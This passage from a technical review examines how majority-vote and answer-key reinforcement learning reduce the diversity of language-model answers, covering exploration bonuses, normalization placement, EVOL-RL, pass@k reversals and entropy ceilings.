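Near collapse, the groups that matter have G − 1 responses with the leading answer and one with another. In a group of eight, the seven leading responses each earn a reward of 1 and a bonus of ln(8/7), while the other earns no reward and a bonus of ln 8. The lone response has the higher total if the bonus's coefficient times ln 7 exceeds 1, so the coefficient must be above 0.514. For a group of G responses, the threshold is 1/ln(G − 1).

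The trainer can also add the bonus after GRPO divides the reward by the standard deviation. In a seven-to-one group, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division makes the reward's advantage about three times as large, while the bonus keeps its original size. The table compares the two placements at a coefficient of 0.6.

| | Advantage of each leading response | Advantage of the lone response |
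|---|---|---|
| No bonus | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Bonus before normalization | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Bonus after normalization | +0.23 | −1.62 |

The same coefficient pushes the policy away from collapse in one case and towards it in the other. Placement also affects hysteresis. If the bonus is added before normalization, the threshold for preventing collapse is the same as the threshold for undoing it. If the bonus is added afterwards, the two thresholds differ, because the standard deviation shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. The table gives the thresholds for free-form answers, where the number of possible answers is unlimited.

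| Group size | Before normalization | After, to prevent collapse | After, to undo collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 32 | 0.291 | 0.705 | 1.674 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

The coefficient needed to prevent collapse is 2.3 to 3.2 times as large after normalization as before it, including the case of ten answers. The coefficient needed to undo collapse is three times as large after normalization in groups of eight and eight times as large in groups of 64.

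If the exploration bonus is part of the objective and is scaled the same way as the reward, then under exact gradients the smallest coefficient that prevents collapse doesn't depend on the learning rate. If the trainer instead mixes the policy with a more even one after every step, the amount of mixing needed grows with the learning rate. A coefficient that works in one training program may therefore fail in another that looks equivalent.

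### Three tests

Hwang and Hwang tested the thresholds in three settings, each closer to real training than the one before.

The first was a small network that chose among 256 ordered actions, with exploration that spread probability to neighbouring actions. When the exploration term was part of the loss, its threshold varied by at most 9% across a tenfold range of learning rates. When it was a separate gradient step, the threshold rose in proportion to the learning rate. The network also showed hysteresis, which for one smoothing width was predicted to occur between 0.143 and 0.283. Between 0.20 and 0.26, policies that started spread out stayed spread out, and most that started collapsed stayed collapsed. Dividing only the reward by its standard deviation removed the hysteresis, as predicted.

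In the second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. Hwang and Hwang started from a collapsed model and slowly raised c under the agreement reward. The majority dissolved at the predicted 0.243 in three of four runs and at 0.240 in the fourth. When they lowered c from a high value, the model collapsed between 0.103 and 0.119, above the predicted 0.088. The gap was wider for the majority vote, with collapse between 0.48 and 0.60 against a predicted 0.363. Random fluctuations probably carry the policy over the barrier before the barrier disappears, so a trainer needs a margin above the lower boundary.

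They then tried the bonus for rare answers with groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64, using both placements and two random seeds. Every run that started with spread-out answers collapsed at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times. This strongly supports the formula, since the largest predicted threshold is six times the smallest.

However, the answers to the 64 questions mostly settled on the same letter, so each run is closer to one observation than to 64. A theory that treats one question at a time leaves out this collective collapse. Ding's bonus for balanced answers targets it, unlike exploration within each question.

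The third test used ordinary TTRL with written solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained for 200 steps on 128 MATH-500 problems in groups of eight. Hwang and Hwang chose the problems so that the initial majority was wrong on about half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of its samples had the same answer. They left out problems that were nearly collapsed at the start or lacked enough readable answers.

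Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of problems collapsed. When a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 was added before normalization, at most 2% collapsed in each of six runs. When the same bonus was added after normalization, 62% to 77% collapsed. Further runs showed that the threshold for preventing collapse was between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before normalization (predicted: 0.514) and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after (predicted: 1.375). In two runs with larger coefficients, the model stopped giving readable answers.

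The formula predicts whether a policy collapses better than it predicts how spread out the policy stays. At a coefficient of 0.6 before normalization, it predicts that the leading answer's share will settle between 71% and 88%, but the measured averages were 56% to 67%.

### More candidates, fewer correct first answers

Preventing collapse had a drawback. The table gives average accuracy on the 128 problems, in per cent. For the last column, a separate model scored 32 solutions to each problem and chose one.

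| | pass@1 | Majority of 32 | pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.4 | 53.7 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| TTRL, no bonus | 48.1 | 50.4 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Bonus before normalization | 36.5 | 51.8 | 71.0 | 56.9 |
| Bonus after normalization | 48.7 | 50.0 | 57.2 | 52.8 |

Compared with plain TTRL, adding the bonus before normalization raised pass@32 by 15 points and lowered pass@1 by 12. Both changes occur because the bonus keeps the model from settling on its majority answer.

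After training with the bonus, pass@1 was one point higher than for the untrained model, but pass@32 was 11 points lower, and choosing the best of 32 solutions worked slightly less well. On these problems, anyone with a good way of choosing among solutions would have done at least as well with the untrained model. The selection of problems makes this a harsh test, since plain TTRL didn't improve majority accuracy on them either. The experiment is good evidence about when collapse happens, but it doesn't show that preventing collapse produces a better model.

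### Temperature and the order of answers

Raising the sampling temperature τ makes the samples more varied early on, because dividing every logit by a larger τ makes the probabilities more even. But if the trainer also uses τ when computing the update, then for a single question the scaled logits z/τ follow the same path as at τ = 1, although under the ordinary gradient they move at 1/τ² times the speed. The pull towards the majority therefore continues until the samples agree.

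Hwang and Hwang simulated 64 combinations of temperature, optimiser and other settings, and 62 of the runs collapsed onto the same answer. Training at a high temperature can make the model more certain when it is later sampled at the normal τ = 1. At τ = 2, the logits must be twice as large to make the samples agree, which makes the policy much sharper at τ = 1. In one example, the policy at τ = 1 reached 99.9% certainty after 100 steps of training at τ = 2, compared with 950 steps of training at τ = 1.

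Even exploration that works can't correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike. If two answers to a question have equal probability, swapping their names doesn't change the expected update, so they stay equal. A trailing answer would have to become equal to the leader before overtaking it, and the two would then stay equal, so the leader is never overtaken. A pull towards the uniform policy, an entropy bonus and a bonus for rare answers all treat answers alike, and judging by its description, TTRL-Guard does too.

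Exploration can keep the correct answer available. With ten answers, the agreement reward and c = 0.09, a wrong leader ends at 91% and each of the other nine answers at 1%. A correct runner-up that started at 30% would also end at 1%, the same as an answer that started near zero. Still, 32 samples would include the correct answer 27% of the time, and a verifier could then pick it out.

A bonus for rarity can also fail to reward the correct answer within a single group. In the group of eight responses where five gave 34, two gave the correct 36 and one gave 40, a bonus of 0.6 before normalization raises the advantage of 40 from −1.29 to +0.43. The advantage of 36 falls from −1.29 to −1.73, because 36 is neither the majority answer nor the rarest.

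The argument about order applies to expected updates on a single question. Sampling noise can change which of two nearly tied answers leads, and because questions share parameters, training on one can change the leading answer to another. In the single-letter test, the answers to collapsed questions did sometimes switch to a different letter.

### EVOL-RL: rewarding new reasoning

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, called EVOL-RL. The winning answer is still the one most responses give. Responses with that answer earn between 0.5 and 1, and responses with other readable answers earn between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the reward depends on the response's novelty. A response without a readable answer earns −1.

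To measure novelty, EVOL-RL turns each response's reasoning into a vector and compares the vectors. A response scores low if it resembles the others on its side or nearly duplicates any response in the group. It also adds a bonus for token entropy and loosens GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a probability, so training can reinforce rare responses with high rewards more strongly.

Because the two reward ranges don't overlap, the majority answer as a whole gains in every divided group. By the single-question theory, the novelty reward therefore can't stop lock-in on a final answer. It can keep several lines of reasoning that lead to that answer in use. It also keeps training active after a group becomes unanimous, since the responses still earn different rewards. Some of the less common reasoning it reinforces may lead to other answers later.

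Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH-500 questions without their answers. They used the same data and settings to run ECHO, a 2026 method from Zhao, Yang and colleagues that combines entropy and confidence. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Test and measure | Untrained | TTRL | ECHO | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 67.4 | 79.3 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 19.0 |
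| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 16.1 |
| MATH-500, pass@16 | 89.6 | 83.2 | 86.4 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| AIME 2025, pass@16 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 31.7 | 41.9 |

EVOL-RL was the only one of the three trained models to beat the untrained model at pass@16 on all three tests, and it did so without losing pass@1. ECHO kept slightly more variety than TTRL, though it might do better with settings tuned by its own developers than with shared settings.

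Lock-in was clearest when the model was trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. With TTRL, it solved 16.7% of them whether it was given one sample or 16. With EVOL-RL, it solved 20.6% with one sample and 40.9% with 16.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at MATH-500 questions on which the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, the share of these questions with at least one correct sampled response fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. So EVOL-RL preserved correct minority answers as well as varied reasoning, which the novelty reward alone doesn't explain.

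Removing parts of the method gives mixed evidence about which parts matter. The table shows pass@16 on AIME 2025, which was not in either training set.

| Version | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full EVOL-RL | 41.9 | 42.0 |
| Without novelty | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 34.3 | 27.8 |
| Without the looser limit | 31.3 | 31.1 |
| Without the last two | 37.4 | 32.2 |

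Zhou and colleagues conclude that, after training on MATH-500, novelty is the part that matters most on hard problems. That holds for AIME 2024, where removing it lowered pass@16 from 43.2% to 27.0%, but on AIME 2025 removing either of the other two parts lowered performance more. Removing both of those parts lowered it less than removing either one alone, so the parts interact and the gain can't be divided among them.

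The same three additions also helped when the rewards came from an answer key. Compared with standard GRPO, they raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AIME 2025, and pass@1 by 8.5 and 7.1 points.

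## Diversity loss measured in reinforcement learning

Training on correct answers also reduces diversity, so only the extra loss under a majority vote can be attributed to the vote. This extra loss is hard to measure because common measures of diversity often give conflicting results and because any model that improves has to lose some variety.

### What each measure captures

| Measure | Captures | Misses |
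|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Uncertainty about each next token | Whether different wordings lead to different answers |
| Entropy of final answers | How evenly the answers share the probability | Different routes to the same answer |
| Number of distinct answers | Rare answers | How often each answer occurs |
| pass@k | Whether a correct answer is still within reach | Variety among correct responses and among wrong ones |
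| Variety of reasoning | Different methods of solution | Depends on how researchers decide that two methods differ |

Token entropy, the measure usually logged during training, is a poor guide to how varied a model's answers are. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports token entropy and answer entropy for one trained model on two mathematics benchmarks. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as those from an answer key.) On one benchmark, answer entropy was 1.64 and token entropy was 0.087. On the other, answer entropy was higher, at 4.88, but token entropy was lower, at 0.065. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also found that training raised average token entropy in some models while lowering answer entropy.

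Some of the variety that token entropy measures has no value. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that entropy falls most in tokens unrelated to the task. For example, a model that stops switching languages partway through a solution loses only token entropy.

### The loss that accuracy requires

If a question has one right answer, a model that gives it more often must spread less probability over the others. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, calculated how much variety a given accuracy still allows. Suppose a position in a board game has n legal moves, k of them equally good and best, and a policy picks one of the best moves with probability p. Its entropy is highest when it spreads p evenly over the best moves and 1 − p evenly over the rest:

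H_max = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + p ln k + (1 − p) ln(n − k).

They call this the iso-accuracy entropy ceiling. Only the gap between a policy's entropy and the ceiling is loss that accuracy doesn't require.

We can see why the correction matters from the question whose answers 34, 36, 40 and 50 start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. Suppose one training run raises the probability of the correct answer, 36, to 0.90, and another raises the probability of the wrong answer, 34, to 0.90. In each run, the remaining answers keep their proportions relative to each other.

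| Policy | Accuracy | Entropy | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1.17 | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| 36 at 0.90 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 34 at 0.90 | 6% | 0.42 | 1.26 | 0.84 |

The two trained policies have almost the same entropy. The accurate one is closer to the maximum variety its accuracy allows than the untrained model was to its own maximum, while the inaccurate one has lost two-thirds of the variety its accuracy allows.

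Sha and colleagues tested the idea on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, not on reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on optimal moves in tic-tac-toe and three variants, then sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game. In most runs, entropy dropped within the first few passes through the data, before accuracy was high, and ended well below the ceiling. Showing the model every best move in a position, instead of one, kept entropy closer to the ceiling. Reasoning before moving lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, but substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe.

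Eight samples are too few to measure the gap precisely. A policy that chooses evenly among eight moves has an entropy of 2.08, but eight samples from it give an average estimate of 1.56. Even a policy at the ceiling would therefore seem to fall short of it. This error can't explain the near-zero entropy of some fine-tuned models, because those models picked the same move nearly every time.

The correction is harder to apply to open-ended mathematics, where the number of possible answers, n, has no natural value. Researchers could reasonably set n to the number of distinct answers the untrained model gives, but the size of the gap would then depend on how many samples they drew.

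### Trading entropy for accuracy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming tasks, using rewards for correct results. Over 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in token entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200. In every run without measures to preserve entropy, performance R followed token entropy H closely:

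R = −a exp(H) + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data, but hardly on the training algorithm. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its predicted maximum, b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

Their explanation of the fall in entropy applies to any reward. For a small update that changes the logits by Δz, the change in entropy is approximately

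ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz),

with the covariance weighted by the policy's own probabilities. Entropy therefore falls when an update favours options that are already probable, and rises when it favours rare ones.

In the worked group of eight responses, five answered 34 and two gave the correct answer. Rewarding the majority answer lowered answer entropy from 1.168 to 1.154, whereas using an answer key raised it to 1.176 because the correct answer was less common. With two possible answers, the expected update from a majority vote always lowers entropy, while the expected update from an answer key raises it as long as the correct answer is the less likely one. The two rewards should therefore reduce diversity in similar ways on questions the model usually gets right, and differ most on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

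The fitted curve doesn't show that losing entropy causes the improvement. In an ordinary run, entropy falls steadily while performance rises, and a smooth curve can relate any two quantities that change this way. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) raises the question of causation because some studies improve performance by preventing entropy collapse and others by minimizing entropy.

The remedies Cui and colleagues propose are evidence against a fixed relation between entropy and score. One of them, KL-Cov, penalizes changes to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of a training library's documentation, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher than under GRPO once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. KL-Cov also had a higher average score over seven benchmarks than GRPO, 40.6% against 38.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and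 52.2% against 45.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one. With the same a and b, higher entropy should have meant a lower score. Cui and colleagues also note that other models and kinds of training data have produced different patterns.

Majority-vote training breaks the relation in the opposite way. The formula predicts the best performance at zero entropy, but He and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly under the vote and accuracy eventually fall too. Low entropy helps only when the model concentrates on correct answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly reports that models with a more severe entropy collapse are worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy less well.

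### When the original model catches up

A loss of entropy matters most if the model can no longer find correct answers it used to find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@k before and after training that rewarded correct answers. The trained models scored higher with one sample, but on every benchmark the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine points higher than the trained one at k = 128.

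Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. Guessing doesn't explain the result on GSM8K, where the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model had one for 23 of 25.

Wu and colleagues drew up to 16,384 samples per question and compared models question by question, which shows gains and losses that would cancel out in an average. Of about 3,400 questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 that its original model never solved, and failed on 175 that the original did solve. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight comparisons, though some differences, such as 23 losses against 16 gains for a 14-billion-parameter model, could easily be due to chance. The losses came with large improvements in reliability.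 On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's accuracy with one attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for the original model, though both solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found that much of the published evidence for such reversals is weaker than it looks in the plots. A convincing reversal requires the trained model to be reliably ahead at some k and reliably behind at a larger one. Separate error bars at each k can't establish this, because values of pass@k at neighbouring k come from the same samples. Yang instead calculated a confidence band for the whole curve. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had studied, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. One narrowly met the standard, and none did after a correction for testing several models.

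The token limit can create or hide a reversal, because a response that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. In one pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, at a limit of 8,000 tokens, the original ran out in 30.6% of its responses and the trained model, DeepScaleR, in 12.2%. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR never fell behind the original at this limit. It fell behind by an amount within the margin of error at 16,000 tokens, and clearly at 32,000.

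Yang then tested the models on 1,060 competition problems, none of them in DeepScaleR's training set, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The table shows each trained model's lead over its original model, in percentage points.

| Model | One sample | 128 samples | Clear reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
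| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

Some models therefore lose access to correct answers, but the losses are small, and training on correct answers does not always cause them. Failure to find a reversal is also weak evidence that none exists. One of the earlier tests, which used 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem, had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size.

### Lock-in on wrong answers without a vote

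The clear reversals come from a small minority of questions. Yang cites two AIME problems that the original model solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Across the models studied, many hard questions became several times easier, while 2% to 3% of the questions the original model could solve became unsolvable in practice.

Such a split raises single-attempt accuracy and lowers pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two questions 2% of the time, and training raises one to 10% and lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy rises from 2% to 5%. With 256 samples, the original model solves about 99% of such questions, but the trained model solves only half.

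On the lost questions, over 99% of the trained model's responses finished normally, and they converged on a single wrong answer, often the original model's most common one. Yang also had the trained model continue from up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution written by the original model, but it still failed on most of the lost questions.

A model trained against an answer key can lock in to the wrong answer it originally favoured, which looks just like lock-in under a majority vote. But an answer key never rewards a wrong answer, however popular it is. If each question had its own independent logits, a group of responses that were all wrong would produce no update, and a group with a correct response would raise that response's probability. The wrong answer must therefore have gained its share of responses through parameters that the question shares with others. A trainer who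 finds this kind of lock-in can't conclude that a consensus reward caused it.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found the same kind of influence during training. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on correct answers and counted the distinct answers each produced for every training question. For comparison, they drew the same number of samples from the untrained models. The models in training at first solved new questions faster than the untrained models, but eventually solved fewer in total. Their number of distinct answers fell below that of the untrained models even on questions they had never solved. Song and colleagues call this the "transfer of diversity degradation".

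One weakness of the comparison is that the two models leave different sets of questions unsolved. If the untrained model solves more questions, its unsolved ones are probably harder and may attract more varied wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring both models on the same questions, with 256 responses to each. For two Qwen models, the entropy of final answers fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions the original model almost never got right, so the transfer seems to be real.

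In Ding's model, confidence that spreads between questions protects against collective collapse. The measurements by Song and colleagues suggest that this spread can also do harm, since confidence that spreads to an unsolved question strengthens whichever wrong answer is ahead.

Song and colleagues try to counter the narrowing with a bonus for answers that the model has rarely given to a question. An answer given N times earns √(1/N), capped at 1. This improved results on the training questions but not consistently on test questions. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for the first three appearances of an answer, zero at the fourth and negative after that, so the model stops repeating earlier answers. A different bonus, which penalizes repeated answers within a single batch, gave a better balance between accuracy and variety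 at test time.

### How correct solutions become less varied

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of diversity among correct solutions to two biases. Selection bias arises because training can reinforce only the solutions it samples. In 16 samples, a solution with a probability of 10% appears at least once 81% of the time, and one with a probability of 1% appears 15% of the time. Reinforcement bias means that, among the correct solutions it samples, training adds more probability to those that were already more likely.

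Only selection bias reduces diversity by their measure, which depends only on the ratios between the solutions' probabilities. If one solution rises from 10% to 20% and another from 1% to 2%, the common one gains more but is still ten times as likely as the other, so the measure doesn't change. In their simplified setting, which keeps the reference policy fixed and optimizes the reward fully, the concentration occurs entirely because training never found some solutions. Repeated GRPO updates add a pull towards the most common correct solution, as in the analysis by Lochab and colleagues.

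The remedy follows from the observation that only variety among correct solutions is useful. Differential smoothing gives correct responses a larger reward if the original model was unlikely to write them, and leaves the reward for wrong responses alone or makes those responses less varied. Gai and colleagues report gains in both pass@1 and pass@k over standard GRPO, of up to 6.7% on AIME 2024. (Their theorem on diversity, as printed, has its inequality the wrong way round for the measure they define.)

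They also suggest why entropy bonuses help in some studies and hurt in others. When a problem has few correct solutions, most of the variety that a bonus preserves is among wrong ones. A bonus improved results on Countdown, where many expressions reach the target, and worsened them on MATH-500. Penalizing entropy had the opposite effects.

The account fits wrong answers less well. It implies that training spreads them out, because the most common errors are punished most, as in the worked example where an answer key scores a group of eight. But Yang found that the model's errors became more concentrated, as did Song and colleagues. The prediction and the findings can both be true if the reward spreads out errors on questions the model sometimes solves, while shared parameters concentrate errors on other questions. A theory that treats each question separately explains only part of the diversity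 loss, even when the reward never measures agreement.

### Formats and styles

Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to settle on one way of writing solutions. This is hard to study in most models because their training data is secret, so for *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The training data included three sets of worked solutions. Two were written in program code, each in its own recognizable format, and the third in ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models to answer grade-school problems correctly.

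The models consistently converged on one of the three formats. In a model with 150 million parameters, TinyGSM, one of the code formats, took over within the first pass through the problems, and most of the accuracy gain came at the same time. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 samples rose by about five points, while pass@64 fell slightly. Training also made style more uniform, including the kind of quotation marks around comments in the code.

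Both accuracy and popularity affected which format won. In one model, TinyGSM won even though it made up only 28% of the initial solutions and the other code format made up 62%. Neutral copying would give TinyGSM roughly a 28% chance of winning, and majority rule would give it almost none. Rewarding answers that match an answer key, however, favours formats that produce correct answers more often, and the winner was usually the most accurate format. When the researchers doubled the amount of the other code format in the original training data, that format won, even though TinyGSM was still more accurate at the start. The model ended up less accurate than the one that had settled on TinyGSM. This resembles the markets in Arthur's work that lock in to an inferior technology.

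A stronger penalty for departing from the reference policy, with a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, preserved some solutions in ordinary language. Pass@64 stayed stable and pass@1 was about the same. The single-question theory would not predict that such a small coefficient could do much to preserve competing answers. Formats may be easier to preserve because rewards based on an answer key don't depend on popularity, so the penalty has to offset only the difference in accuracy between formats.

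A majority vote could select different formats from those an answer key would. Suppose 62% of responses use format A, which gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Another 28% use format B, which is right 40% of the time and has scattered errors, and the rest are unreadable. An answer key rewards B more often than A. In a large group, however, the wrong answer wins the vote with 31% of responses, against 30% for the correct one, so the vote rewards half of A's responses and almost none of B's. Consensus-rewarded training should therefore favour formats whose wrong answers tend to match. Researchers could test this on the models from *Echo Chamber*.

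### The same model under both rewards

He and colleagues found that token entropy fell faster when the vote determined the reward than when the answer key did. Both runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same 17,000 or so problems, and matched comparisons like this are hard to find. Early in training, the run rewarded by the vote scored as well as the other on three competition benchmarks, and sometimes better, so higher accuracy can explain at most a small part of the difference in entropy.

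The runs need to be matched because settings other than the reward also change entropy. One is clipping, the limit that GRPO places on changes in probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. A reader comparing separate studies could therefore mistake the effect of different clipping for an effect of the reward.

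Even the matched runs differ in how many questions produce an update. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct response, so rewards based on the answer key produce no update. Rewards based on the vote still produce one in each of those groups unless all eight responses agree. Some of the faster fall in entropy may therefore come from training on more questions per update rather than from rewarding agreement. Comparing the runs after equal numbers of non-zero updates would separate the two explanations.

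In three other studies, Shafayat and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wilson, Huang and Huang trained the same model on the same questions with both rewards. They compared accuracy but gave no figure for how much more diversity the vote removes.

Comparisons across unmatched experiments suggest that the extra loss is concentrated on the training questions. In Hwang and Hwang's test, plain majority-vote training lowered pass@32 by about 25 points on its training problems, though that set was designed to include many problems where the initial majority was wrong. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model by majority vote on MATH-500, its pass@16 fell by 4.4 and 0.1 points on the two AIME sets, which it had not trained on. These losses are close to the two-point loss at k = 128 that Yang measured after training on correct answers, although the models and the numbers of samples differ.

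A better test would record accuracy and answer entropy on every training question under both rewards, then compare how far entropy falls below the iso-accuracy ceiling. When the initial majority is right, both rewards push towards the same answer, so the gaps should be similar. When the majority is wrong, a large gap only under the vote would be diversity loss caused by the consensus reward, while a large gap under both rewards would suggest that shared parameters are the cause.
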